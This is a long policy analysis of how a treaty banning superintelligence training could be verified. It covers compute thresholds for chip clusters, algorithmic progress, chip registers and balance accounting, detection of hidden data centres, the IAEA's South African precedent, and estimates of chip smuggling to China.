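**Old data-centre chips.** The ban would cover a university department's cluster of 130 V100s, although the chips are nine years old and cheap second-hand. The limit is stricter on V100s and A100s than on H100s, because the older chips can't do 8-bit floating-point arithmetic. A cluster of V100s or A100s at the limit would take four years to reach 10^24 FLOP, whereas 16 H100s would take two. On speed alone, a legislator could double the allowance for the older chips, and a cluster at the new limit would still take as long as the 16 H100s.

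A limit based only on speed allows clusters with far more memory than 16 H100s. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, calculates that 50 A100s fit under the limit, as do 49 of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips or 80 of Google's TPU v5e. In the 80 GB version, the 50 A100s have 4,000 GB of memory, compared with 1,280 GB for 16 H100s, so they can hold a model about three times as large. Rahman proposes to cover any cluster that exceeds 16 H100s in either speed or memory. Under that rule, 17 of these A100s would make a covered cluster instead of 51, and 14 H20s instead of 108. This seems a clear improvement on the draft, because it would close the gap that the H20 exposed in the export controls. Rahman expects the rule to burden few people, since a standard server of eight H100s has only 640 GB.

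Forty-eight RTX 4090 gaming cards just exceed the limit of 16 H100e, and they could belong to an e-sports arena, an animation studio or a well-stocked computer shop. They would make a poorer training cluster than you would expect from their TPP. Nvidia rates the card at half its top speed when the card keeps running totals at the higher precision developers normally use in training, so 48 cards would perform more like 8 H100s. They also lack the fast direct links that connect data-centre chips. Slower cards pose less of a problem, since exceeding the limit would take 262 of Nvidia's RTX 4060s.

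The draft's phrase about chips in the same place is a bigger problem here than the number. Read literally, it covers a block of flats whose tenants own 48 such cards between them, even though no tenant controls more than one or two. Counting together only chips that one person or organisation controls would exempt the tenants. The shop would still have to report its stock, which is reasonable because a buyer could turn the cards into a working cluster within days.

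**A weather supercomputer.** The US National Weather Service runs its forecasts on twin machines that contain ordinary processors and no accelerators. When they entered service in 2022, each had a top speed of 12,100 trillion FLOP/s at 64-bit precision. Each therefore has a TPP of 774,400, or 49 H100e, about three times the limit. This overstates its capacity for AI training, where it would match 24 H100s at best, because its processors run twice as fast at 32 bits as at 64 but no faster at 16 than at 32.

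By the same arithmetic, a web-hosting company's data centre would exceed the limit with about 1,700 server processors of that type. These would use roughly 35 times as much electricity as 16 H100s, so they would be an unattractive way to train a forbidden model. An annex could reasonably exempt processors without matrix-multiplication circuits, or require only a declaration from their owners.

Switzerland's weather service, by contrast, uses part of Alps, a supercomputer in Lugano. Alps has 10,752 Nvidia GH200s, each about as fast as an H100. At 8-bit precision and 50 per cent utilisation, the whole machine could pass 10^24 FLOP in just over a day. A test based on a machine's purpose would exempt both countries' machines as weather computers, even though only the Swiss one could quickly train a prohibited model.

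Nvidia's DGX Spark, a desktop computer, has 128 GB of memory, more than an H100, but only about an eighth of the H100's speed. It would need five years to reach even 10^22 FLOP at 16-bit precision. Apple has sold a desktop computer with 512 GB, and three of these have more memory than 16 H100s. Rahman's memory limit would not affect these desktops because it counts only high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and they use slower kinds. If a legislator changed the limit to count all memory, three of the Apple computers in a design studio could become a covered cluster.

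Exempting desktops from a ban is safe only while no dangerous model exists that they could run. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) points out that a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. If someone trained a catastrophically dangerous model, governments would have to monitor even small clusters capable of running it, which Barnett thinks might be prohibitively difficult.

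**Many small clusters training together.** Rahman concludes that developers could exceed the draft's training limit by connecting sites that are each below the cluster limit, though this would cost more than training in one data centre. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares this to splitting bank deposits to avoid anti-money-laundering reports. The draft already covers this legally, because chips networked to perform workloads together count as one cluster wherever they are. Finding such clusters is a matter for registration and inspection.

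*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites Mueller's argument that AI computation is just distributed computing, so governing it would require control over all distributed computing, which he considers unrealistic at best. This would be a strong objection to a ban that relied on cluster size alone, so the limit on training has to apply whatever the size of the cluster, as it does in the MIRI draft agreement. But a ban can succeed without controlling every computer if it makes large training runs slow, expensive and likely to attract attention. Splitting a run among many sites makes it more expensive and means that more people know about it.

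### How better algorithms lower the limit

All these thresholds are based on the algorithms of a particular year. When researchers find a way to reach the same ability with a third of the computation, a training run of 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP can produce a model that previously required 10^24. According to Barnett, governments then have to lower the limit on training at monitored sites and monitor smaller clusters, because those clusters can now do training that used to require larger ones. If this continued until a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model, limits on computation would probably become unworkable.

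How soon that could happen depends on a rate that researchers dispute. The threefold estimate that Scher and colleagues cite comes from Ho and colleagues, who studied models from 2012 to 2023 and counted only pre-training, the first and largest phase of training. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of roughly three- to fourfold, including one from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of about tenfold once post-training is included, with an 80 per cent interval from twofold to fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16-fold or 60-fold from models released between 2023 and 2025, depending on how one averages the data.

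The next table shows how quickly the limit of 16 H100e would have to fall to give the same protection, if that limit has no safety margin at the start. The sixfold rate is an intermediate value, and the lowest rate is Rahman's assumption for a world in which the agreement slows research without stopping it.

| Yearly improvement | Limit after 1 year (H100e) | After 3 years (H100e) | Time until one RTX 4090 reaches the limit |
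|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 10.7 | 4.7 | 9.5 years |
| 3-fold | 5.3 | 0.6 | 3.5 years |
| 6-fold | 2.7 | 0.07 | 2.2 years |
| 10-fold | 1.6 | 0.02 | 20 months |
| 16-fold | 1.0 | 0.004 | 17 months |
| 60-fold | 0.3 | 0.0001 | 11 months |

At the threefold rate, a single server with eight H100s would become a covered cluster within a year. Six RTX 4090s would be covered after two years, and a single H100 after three. These additions would hardly change the total capacity under the ban, since large data centres already hold most of it, but they would greatly increase the number of owners. If ten million people each had a card as fast as an RTX 4090, the ban would cover an extra 3.3 million H100e, on top of a stock of about 50 million, and the register would gain ten million households.

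A safety margin would delay this, but not for long if the rate is high. A thousandfold margin would last a little over six years at threefold a year, three years at tenfold, and about 20 months at 60-fold.

The highest estimates are based on little data. For each level of ability, the MIRI analysis finds the models that reached it with less training computation than any earlier model, and measures how fast that minimum fell. The results for individual levels ranged from about twofold to 30,000-fold a year. In the discussion below *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic argued that this wide range made the method unreliable, and that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had driven the result. The author reran the analysis without them and got 16-fold and 44-fold. The critic withdrew the point about the two models and agreed that threefold was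 too low for this kind of progress, but still argued that the method overstates it, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to the tests. The author forecast about 20-fold, with an 80 per cent interval from twofold to 200-fold.

Even if the measurement is accurate, it may not suit a ban. It shows how quickly developers catch up with an ability that an earlier model already had, often by training a small model on the output of a large one. No superintelligence exists yet to copy in this way. The relevant rate for a ban is how fast the computation needed for a first superintelligence is falling, and that rate may well be lower. The catch-up rate is more relevant to lesser dangers, such as a model that can automate AI research, once one developer has built it.

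Epoch AI gives another reason to expect small clusters to gain less, which is that some improvements help more in larger training runs. In one experiment, replacing an older type of network with a transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10^15 FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. If this holds generally, the table overstates how fast small clusters become dangerous. But the evidence comes mainly from one paper, which extrapolated its results to a scale about five orders of magnitude beyond its largest experiments.

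A legislator could reasonably plan for tenfold progress a year until restrictions on research take effect, and hope for about 1.5-fold a year afterwards. MIRI expects its agreement to take one or two years to come into force. If it took two years at the tenfold rate, a limit of 16 H100e would have to be lowered to 0.16, less than half an RTX 4090, to have the same effect by the time inspections began. A limit written into a bill today therefore needs either a large margin or a set date for recalculating it.

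Under a permanent ban, officials would have to repeat that calculation indefinitely, because even slow progress eventually overtakes a fixed limit. Scher and colleagues' proposal would let the head of the treaty's technical body lower the cluster limit at once if delay would be a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it, so either the United States or China could restore the old limit by withholding approval. In the draft on the book's website, a majority of a fifteen-member council decides. A safer rule would keep the lower limit in force until the council voted to raise it.

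## Registering the stock and finding what is missing

Once owners have registered their accelerators, the authority has to check that the chips match their entries and that owners haven't left any out. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, checks a state's declaration of its nuclear material for the same two properties, which it calls correctness and completeness. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) applies the same test to large groups of AI chips.

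A company's declaration of 50,000 chips is correct if all of them are in place and have the right serial numbers. But the declaration is incomplete if the company also keeps 5,000 chips in an undeclared warehouse, and inspectors would not discover those by examining the declared ones.

Inspectors can check whether the register's entries are correct by visiting a small random sample of the listed chips. If one entry in a hundred is false and inspectors check 300, their chance of finding at least one false entry is 1 − 0.99^300, or 95 per cent. They need about the same number of visits whether the register lists 100,000 chips or 20 million.

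To check that the register is complete, inspectors need a list that the owners didn't write, and the best one is the chipmakers' production records. Inspectors could draw 300 serial numbers at random from Nvidia's shipments and ask to see each chip. If 1 per cent of the shipped chips were hidden, the sample would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Baker and colleagues propose a check of this kind, in which inspectors track random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction. The result can be hard to interpret, though, because a missing chip may have been scrapped years ago.

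### The balance of chips

An authority can make the same comparison for the whole stock with a subtraction:

unaccounted for = made − verifiably destroyed − registered

Nuclear accountants calculate a similar figure, called material unaccounted for. It is a small difference between large numbers, so a modest error in either number can be larger than the difference itself. If 20 million chips were made and an authority's estimate is 5 per cent too high, a million chips will seem to be missing, five times the 200,000 that a state would have if it had hidden 1 per cent of the total.

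The number of chips made comes from the factories. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, fewer than two dozen plants could make advanced chips in 2023, so an authority would have few sets of records to collect. Estimates based on revenue are too rough, as the million-chip discrepancy over Amazon's Trainium2 shows. Factory serial numbers would give a nearly exact count if the factories were honest, but the United States would have to trust Huawei's records and China would have to trust Nvidia's. Memory deliveries offer a partial check. Every H100 carries five stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which only three firms make (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026, *How to Catch a GPU*). A designer that underreported its chips would have bought more memory than its declared output could use.

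The number of **chips destroyed** is the weakest figure, because no owner has yet had to prove that a chip no longer works. Scher and colleagues would treat broken chips as working until the treaty's technical body certified their destruction, so the verified total would start near zero. If owners had already thrown away 3 per cent of 20 million chips, the balance would show 600,000 missing chips that no longer exist. Recyclers' receipts could explain some of them, but receipts are easy to forge, and anyone hiding a working chip would probably claim to have scrapped it in, say, 2024.

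The register of chips will contain mistakes, because clerks will enter some chips twice and miss others in transit. Deliberate errors are worse. If a state hides 10,000 chips and registers 10,000 imaginary ones, its totals will still balance, so the authority has to match serial numbers one by one as well as compare totals. Checking a sample of the register for false entries also guards against this.

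The MIRI draft agreement makes missing chips harder to count because it requires registration only for covered clusters, those above 16 H100e. Ten thousand laboratories with one server of eight H100s each could legally keep 80,000 H100e off the register, and the authority could not tell from the totals whether those chips were in laboratories or in a secret cluster. Scher and colleagues don't expect to find many such unregistered chips, and ask governments only to make reasonable efforts to monitor sales above one H100e. They mention compulsory registration of all these chips as a stricter alternative. This seems worth the trouble, because owners of exempt servers would only have to fill in a form, not admit inspectors, and the authority could then account for nearly every data-centre chip.

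Koopmanschap and Barten made a rough version of this balance from Epoch AI's data. They could trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that owned them. Chinese owners held about 1.1 million of the rest, and other owners, some known and some not, held 3.4 million. They expect that investigators could trace much of this remainder, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. The limit holds only if the known owners are honest. An inspector who knows that Microsoft bought a chip still doesn't know which building it is in, and a government that enlisted a large cloud company could also hide some of the 15.7 million traced chips.

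### The register and its timetable

Each party to the MIRI draft agreement would have to submit a register of covered clusters within 120 days after the agreement takes effect. The register would list the chips' location, type, quantity, interconnections and, where available, serial numbers. Parties would not have to list the owners, which is odd because inspectors would need to know whom to question about a missing chip.

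Parties would update the register at least every 90 days. Quarterly updates alone would come too late, because a thousand H100s running at 8-bit precision and half their top speed could pass the 10^24 FLOP limit in 12 days. The draft therefore also requires 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval before anyone transfers chips.

An appendix to the draft gives a timetable for the search, which starts with the largest clusters, and rates the search methods for each cluster size. The next table shows a selection. In each pair, the first rating is for a government searching its own territory, and the second is for other states checking on that government. "Good" means very useful, and "some" means useful but not dependable.

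| | 10,000 H100e | 1,000 H100e | 100 H100e | 16 H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorities monitor all larger clusters by | day 1 | day 10 | day 100 | year 2 |
| Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | 1.2 days | 12 days | 117 days | 2 years |
| Mandatory reporting | good / good | good / good | good / good | good / good |
| Sales records | good / good | good / good | some / good | some / good |
| Satellite and aerial images | good / good | some / some | – | – |
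| Power data | some / good | – | – | – |
| Interviews | good / some | good / some | good / some | some / some |
| Inspections | good / good | good / good | good / good | some / some |
| Whistleblowers | some / good | some / good | some / good | some / good |

A government can compel its own citizens to answer questions, so interviews help it more than they help foreign states. Foreign states depend more on whistleblowers because they have fewer other ways to learn what happens inside a military base. The ratings for sales records are harder to understand, because Scher and colleagues rate these records more useful to foreign inspectors, whom they expect to see only samples, than to domestic authorities, who would hold the full set.

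Starting with the largest clusters makes sense because they are both the most dangerous and the easiest to find. Scher and colleagues assume that cluster sizes follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few very large clusters hold most of the chips. If so, authorities would secure most of the capacity within days and spend the next two years on many small sites.

The first deadline would be impossible to meet without preparation. Scher and colleagues expect governments to be tracking clusters above 1,000 H100e before the agreement takes effect, and to send staff to the major data centres on the first day to stop anyone removing chips. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), found no technical obstacle to tracking shipments or inspecting data centres periodically. They gave their lowest readiness rating to hardware that reports a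 chip's location remotely. They want international tracking to begin soon because delay will make it harder. Physical inspection could start immediately, as Scher and Thiergart note in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), but only where inspectors can get into the building.

In a staged search, the owner of 900 chips would also know on day 1 that inspectors might not arrive for another 99 days, and could use that time to disperse the chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this risk. A government could reduce it by collecting every distributor's sales records on the first day, even if following them up took months.

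The treaty text requires a register of every covered cluster within 120 days, but the appendix gives authorities two years to find clusters of between 16 and 100 H100e. Some honest governments would therefore submit incomplete registers. The parties could agree to treat a small cluster found in month 15 as a correction if the government reports it, and as a possible violation if foreign inspectors find it first.

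### Finding undeclared clusters

Satellites work well only for finding large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that a cluster of 10,000 H100e produces about 10 MW of heat, which operators usually remove with cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. The cluster fits into about 2,000 square metres, and only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings under about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a cooling tower on such a small building stands out. The cooling equipment for a cluster of 1,000 H100e looks like that of a hospital or supermarket. A cluster of 100 fits into a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

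Koopmanschap and Barten cite an image classifier built by Joshua Clymer, which recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. They admit that this is weak evidence for a threshold. Intelligence agencies may do better with equipment they don't discuss in public. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examines two well-known sites, xAI's Colossus and a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, but watching a known site grow is much easier than finding an unknown one.

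Electricity records become less useful at about the same size. Perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centres in the world draw more than 10 MW, few enough for inspectors to visit. Inspectors would also have to visit other heavy users, including aluminium smelters that someone might have converted and cryptocurrency mines. The United States alone has 137 known mines, some of which draw many times more than 10 MW. But a cluster of 100 H100e draws only about 100 kW, as do a great many ordinary businesses.

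These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide the cluster. A state could hide one underground or inside a factory that already uses a lot of power. Koopmanschap and Barten think 100,000 H100e would be difficult to conceal, but that inspectors could not rule out a hidden cluster of that size with full confidence. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) likewise found that satellites and other remote methods can detect large AI infrastructure, but are limited when someone makes a concerted effort to hide it.

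For this reason Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and inspections of suspect sites as supplements. To guard against undeclared clusters, they rely mainly on tracing chips from the factory and on the people who would have to know about the site. Satellites would miss a data centre under the sea, for example, but few companies know how to build one, and their employees might talk. Scher and colleagues rate inspections much more highly. The two views are compatible, because an inspector who enters a data centre will recognise it at once but must first be told where it is.

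The more people a secret project needs, the more likely it is that one of them will report it. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to its first Gemini models. If each of 287 people had a 1 per cent chance of reporting the project in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report would be 94 per cent. With 20 people it would be 18 per cent. With 287 people whom a security service had selected for loyalty, each with a 0.1 per cent chance, it would be 25 per cent. Assuming independence overstates these chances, because people who work together under surveillance tend to stay silent together. Baker and colleagues expect AI to take over more of the engineering, which would leave fewer people who could report a project.

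Ben Harack and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), analyse several possible agreements under deliberately pessimistic technical and political assumptions. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals and report that they suggest much the same methods for finding hidden capacity: satellite and aerial images, power data, interviews and whistleblowers. They add that none of the eight assesses whether its methods still work as clusters shrink, but the appendix to the MIRI draft agreement does rate methods by cluster size. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) catalogues 28 ways of checking compliance, some of them aimed at covert projects, but ranks them by an informal judgement of costs and benefits. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of the probability that all these methods together would find a covert site, so a negotiator who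 wants one will have to get it from an intelligence agency.

### What one missing per cent could do

Suppose that the stock is 20 million H100e, as it was at the end of 2025, and that the search misses 1 per cent. The missing 200,000 H100e, networked and running at half their top speed at 8-bit precision, would perform

200,000 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.5 ≈ 2 × 10^20 operations per second.

At that rate they would reach 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 500 times the draft's limit, in about 29 days. At 16-bit precision they would need 58 days.

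Such a cluster would draw about 200 MW, which makes it the easiest kind to find with satellites and power data. Someone who feared detection would divide the chips among smaller sites. The next table shows what one site could do alone. Its last column assumes, for illustration, that intelligence agencies have a 50 per cent chance each year of finding any given site, whatever its size.

| Size of one hidden site | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 5 × 10^26 FLOP | Chance of finishing the larger run unnoticed |
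|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 H100e | 84 minutes | 29 days | 95% |
| 10,000 H100e | 28 hours | 1.6 years | 33% |
| 1,000 H100e | 12 days | 16 years | under 0.01% |

The size of the largest hidden site therefore matters more than the total number of missing chips. The hiders could link 200 sites of 1,000 chips each to recover some of the lost speed, but they would then have to hide 200 buildings, their staff and the heavy data traffic between them. Inspectors who found one site could also use it to find the rest.

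The table shows that runs at the lower limit, 10^24 FLOP, would be harder to interrupt. A site of 1,000 H100e could pass that limit in 12 days, and agencies with even odds of finding the site within a year would have about a 2 per cent chance of finding it in time. Inspectors can hope to interrupt a secret training run as large as those of 2025, but they can't expect to interrupt every run that exceeds the treaty's limit.

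### South Africa's uranium

Designers of AI agreements often look to the IAEA. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines the agency's methods one by one. In South Africa, the agency found it unusually hard to check that a country had declared everything. South Africa had secretly built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. That October it gave the IAEA an inventory of its nuclear material. Inspectors could measure whatever was on the list, but to learn whether South Africa had left some highly enriched uranium off it, they had to work out how much a pilot enrichment plant had made between the 1970s and its closure in 1990.

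An enrichment plant turns natural uranium into a little product rich in the isotope uranium-235 and a lot of waste, called tails, that has lost some of it. None of the uranium-235 vanishes, so inspectors can calculate the product from the other quantities:

*P* = *F* × (*f* − *w*) / (*p* − *w*)

Here *F* is the mass of natural uranium fed in, *P* is the mass of product, and *f*, *p* and *w* are the shares of uranium-235 in the natural uranium, the product and the tails. In an example with round figures rather than South Africa's own, a plant uses 100 tonnes of natural uranium at 0.711 per cent to make product at 90 per cent, leaving tails at 0.45 per cent. It should have made about 292 kg of product. If the tails really averaged 0.40 per cent, it made 347 kg. An error of 0.05 percentage points in the tails figure therefore changes the result by 55 kg, roughly the amount in one South African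 bomb.

The IAEA's early calculations left an apparent discrepancy. In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk disclosed the weapons programme, and his government gave inspectors wider access. They studied the plant's operating records and interviewed people who had worked in the programme. That September, more than two years after South Africa had joined the treaty, the agency reported that the declared amount was consistent with what the plant could have produced. The evidence did not prove that every kilogram had been declared.

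Chips are easier to account for than uranium in one respect, because they can be counted individually and carry serial numbers. But in South Africa the IAEA was dealing with one closed plant and a government that wanted to be believed. A ban on superintelligence would involve millions of chips in dozens of countries, including some that smugglers have moved to places that sales records don't show. The IAEA's inspectors could also check the production figures against the tails, the depleted uranium left over from enrichment. False figures would not have matched, because the uranium leaving the plant had to equal what went in. Chip factories leave no waste that reveals their output so directly, although memory deliveries come close.

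South Africa's surviving records were essential. Governments could apply that lesson long before anyone agrees on a ban by requiring chipmakers, distributors, cloud companies and recyclers to preserve their records of sales, repairs and disposals. This would cost little, and it can't be done after the records have been discarded.

### How much uncertainty rivals could accept

No search will account for every chip, so rival states would have to decide how many missing chips they can tolerate. Baker and colleagues mention 90 per cent confidence in compliance as a level that a verifier might accept. They add that a verification system is about as strong as its weakest part, because a cheat will choose the violation inspectors are least likely to notice. Near-perfect monitoring of declared data centres would therefore do little to reassure a state that thinks its rival has an undeclared one.

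Arms controllers have a standard for verification that doesn't require certainty. When the US Senate considered the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 1988, the negotiator Paul Nitze called verification effective if the United States could detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side its benefit. A few hidden missiles might not have mattered, because they would hardly have changed the balance between two large arsenals.

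The standard is harder to apply to superintelligence, because nobody knows how much computation would be significant. If the amount were 5 × 10^26 FLOP or more, rivals could tolerate scattered undeclared sites with 1,000 H100e each, since each site would need at least 16 years to reach it. If slightly more than 10^24 FLOP were enough, one such site could be decisive within two weeks. How many missing chips a government tolerates should therefore depend on how much computation it thinks is required, and governments with different estimates will disagree about whether a register is good enough.

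Baker and colleagues think that controls of this kind probably can't prevent violations indefinitely, because chips become faster and more plentiful while algorithms need fewer of them. They see verification as a way to gain time to prepare defences. This is a serious objection to a permanent ban, but part of it depends on factories continuing to make better chips. A ban that closed the factories would remove that part. Algorithms would still improve, so inspectors would need to look for ever smaller clusters.

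A permanent ban gives inspectors more time. Suppose a government initially thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its rival has a secret site, and suppose its agencies would have a 50 per cent chance each year of finding one if it existed. After three years without a discovery, the government's estimate should fall to 3 per cent. It would fall more slowly in practice, because whatever concealed the site in the first year would probably still conceal it in the third. The estimate would also be highest at the start, when the rivals would be least used to trusting each other.

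Hundreds of thousands of scrapped chips could make an honest state look guilty, so it needs protection too. The MIRI draft agreement gives an accused party 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to answer it, after which the accuser can seek an inspection. Baker and colleagues suggest responding to ambiguous evidence in steps, starting with requests for clarification, then moving to more intrusive checks, and then to temporary shutdowns of suspect clusters and partial penalties.

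Rivals could avoid many of these disputes by agreeing in advance how large a gap they will accept for each model of chip. The allowance could be large for a V100 from 2017, which is slow and may well have been scrapped without a receipt. It could be close to zero for chips less than two years old, because the makers' records are recent and few of the chips should have failed. At recent growth rates, these newer chips make up more than four-fifths of the world's computing capacity.

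## Resale, repair and smuggling

An agreed allowance for missing chips would soon become meaningless if authorities couldn't track chips that change hands after the first count. In this secondary market, owners resell accelerators, lease them out, borrow against them and send them for repair, and smugglers carry some across borders. Most of these dealings are lawful, and some leave better records than others.

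### The lawful market

Cloud companies sell accelerators when they replace them with newer ones. Start-ups sell theirs when they run out of money, and leasing companies sell when a lease ends. Brokers and refurbishers buy the accelerators in bulk, test them and resell them to smaller cloud companies, universities and individuals.

Far more chips are for rent than for resale. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* roughly estimates that customers could rent about 9 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025. Renting an H100 cost up to $8 an hour in 2023 and often $2 to $3 in 2025. At $2 an hour, a chip rented 70 per cent of the time brings in about $12,000 a year, enough to cover a $30,000 purchase price in two and a half years, before electricity and staff costs.

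Some owners use their chips as security for loans. CoreWeave, an American cloud company, borrowed $2.3 billion in 2023 and $7.5 billion in 2024 against its Nvidia chips and related customer contracts. If such a borrower defaults, the lenders can seize and sell the chips, so they have a reason to know which chips secure the loan and where those chips are.

The repair trade is smaller and harder to follow. Nvidia does not support or repair restricted products, a spokesman told Maruccia in *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*, and independent shops in China now do this work. In July 2025 Reuters reported that about a dozen firms specialised in it, and that one in Shenzhen repaired up to 500 Nvidia AI chips a month. At the 9 per cent annual failure rate used earlier, 6,000 broken chips a year would imply about 67,000 in service, so an inspector can use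 a shop's repair records to estimate roughly how many accelerators its customers own. Scher and colleagues want authorities to monitor the trade for such evidence. They also suggest that governments buy broken chips cheaply and certify their destruction, before anyone can repair them for an unmonitored site.

### Which deals leave records

| Transaction | What changes | Records it usually leaves |
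|---|---|---|
| Cloud rental | the user | contract, bills, logs of who used which machine |
| Lease | the user, often the location | lease schedule and insurance papers, often with serial numbers |
| Loan against chips | nothing, unless the borrower defaults | loan agreement, lender's audits and, in the US, usually a public notice of the lender's claim |
| Sale of a company that owns chips | the ultimate owner | company filings, which rarely mention individual chips |
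| Sale through a dealer | owner and location | invoice and shipping papers, sometimes serial numbers |
| Warranty replacement | the chip itself | manufacturer's list of old and new serial numbers |
| Independent repair | location, sometimes parts | a receipt at most |
| Private resale | owner and location | often nothing |

The best records come from deals in which the chip doesn't move or a finance company has money at stake. Records are weakest for private resale and independent repair, which both involve moving the chip. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposes that the Commerce Department's export-control bureau require notice of every export, re-export and change of ownership of a controlled chip. The bureau could do this under its existing powers. The proposal is aimed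 at chips outside the United States, so a ban would need the same rule for domestic sales.

Nvidia's spokesman says the company already tracks all sales of its GPUs, including older ones on the secondary market. The case of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, gives reason to doubt this. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites reporting that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between 2023 and November 2025, while Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. This is the register's balance equation applied to one company, and it has the same weakness, because the subtraction doesn't show where the other 50,000 or so went. Epoch AI says it is possible that none of them reached China. Megaspeed's ownership is also hard to establish. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, found a web of owners who may have ties to China. A register therefore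 needs to record the people who ultimately control a company as well as the company's name.

A customer on another continent can rent a chip without any change in its owner or location, so a register of owners alone would not identify that customer. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule against Chinese developers renting restricted chips in overseas data centres, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

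### How many chips smugglers have taken to China

The best-studied unrecorded flow of chips is to China, in breach of American export controls. CNAS estimated it at about 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Its analysts modelled shell companies that bought small lots from resellers, and real cloud companies that acted as fronts, buying large lots and sending part of them on. They ran the model many times, drawing the number of fronts, the order sizes and other unknowns at random from plausible ranges, and took the range of the estimate from the spread of the results. The analysts also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s. They call these data patchy and probably unreliable.

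Epoch AI estimated the total up to the end of 2025 in two ways:

- **From the export side**, it listed the cases that prosecutors and journalists had alleged, which came to about 282,000 H100e. It marked this down for doubtful allegations, then scaled it up on the assumption that about a quarter of all diversion comes to light. The result was 530,000 H100e.
- **From the Chinese side**, it multiplied the number of sellers by the volume each one handled, and added an allowance for buyers who bypass sellers. That gave 700,000 H100e.

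The combined median estimate of diverted chips is 660,000 H100e, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Two allegations, one about Megaspeed and one about servers made by the Californian company Super Micro, account for nine-tenths of the first list. The detection rate is also a guess, based partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud. If only a tenth of diversion were detected, the same cases would imply two and a half times as many chips.

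Scher and colleagues say smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s to China, but don't explain how they arrived at this. The three ranges overlap, but they are not fully independent, because Epoch AI took its seller numbers for 2024 from CNAS.

Customs data provide a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises a comparison in which China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The $3.2 billion gap would pay for 80,000 accelerators at $40,000 each. Trade statistics often disagree for reasons other than smuggling, so the gap is evidence of a large flow but not a measure of its size. C4ADS looked for individual shipments and identified only 50 that were diverted to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth $13.4 million in total, less than half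 a per cent of the gap.

A negotiator should expect smuggled chips in China equivalent to several hundred thousand H100s, and possibly more than a million. Many may be easy for Beijing to find, because selling them is not illegal inside China, as Epoch AI notes. Their owners have less to fear from Beijing than from Washington, which might punish their suppliers.

Holders of smuggled chips will be reluctant to declare them if prosecutors can use the declarations as evidence. The US Supreme Court addressed the same problem with guns in 1968, when it ruled in *Haynes v. United States* that the government couldn't punish a man for failing to register a firearm if registering it would have incriminated him. Congress responded with a thirty-day amnesty and barred prosecutors from using registrations as evidence of earlier offences. A chip register would need similar protections, even though they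 would let some smugglers escape punishment.

### Prosecutions

The table lists the main American cases of 2025 and 2026.

| Charges announced | Defendants | Value of the trade |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Ho, Raymond, Li and Chen | hundreds of GPUs; one supplier received $2 million |
| December 2025 | Hao Global and others ("Operation Gatekeeper") | at least $160 million, including attempted exports |
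| March 2026 | Liaw, Chang and Sun | about $2.5 billion |
| March 2026 | Zheng, Kelly and English | millions of dollars |
| October 2026 | Lui | more than $300 million |

Much of this is still alleged, but Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor in the $2.5 billion case, has pleaded guilty to four counts, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Super Micro is not a defendant. Greg Lui, who owns a computer company near Los Angeles, was arrested on 1 October. In June 2026 a Californian court sentenced a Chinese national to only one year and one day for conspiring to export AI chips, according to Clough (2026), *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*.

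The cases in the table total about $3 billion. Epoch AI's median estimate of 466,000 smuggled chips would be worth about $14 billion at $30,000 each, so these cases cover roughly a fifth of the estimated trade, or less if some of the exports failed.

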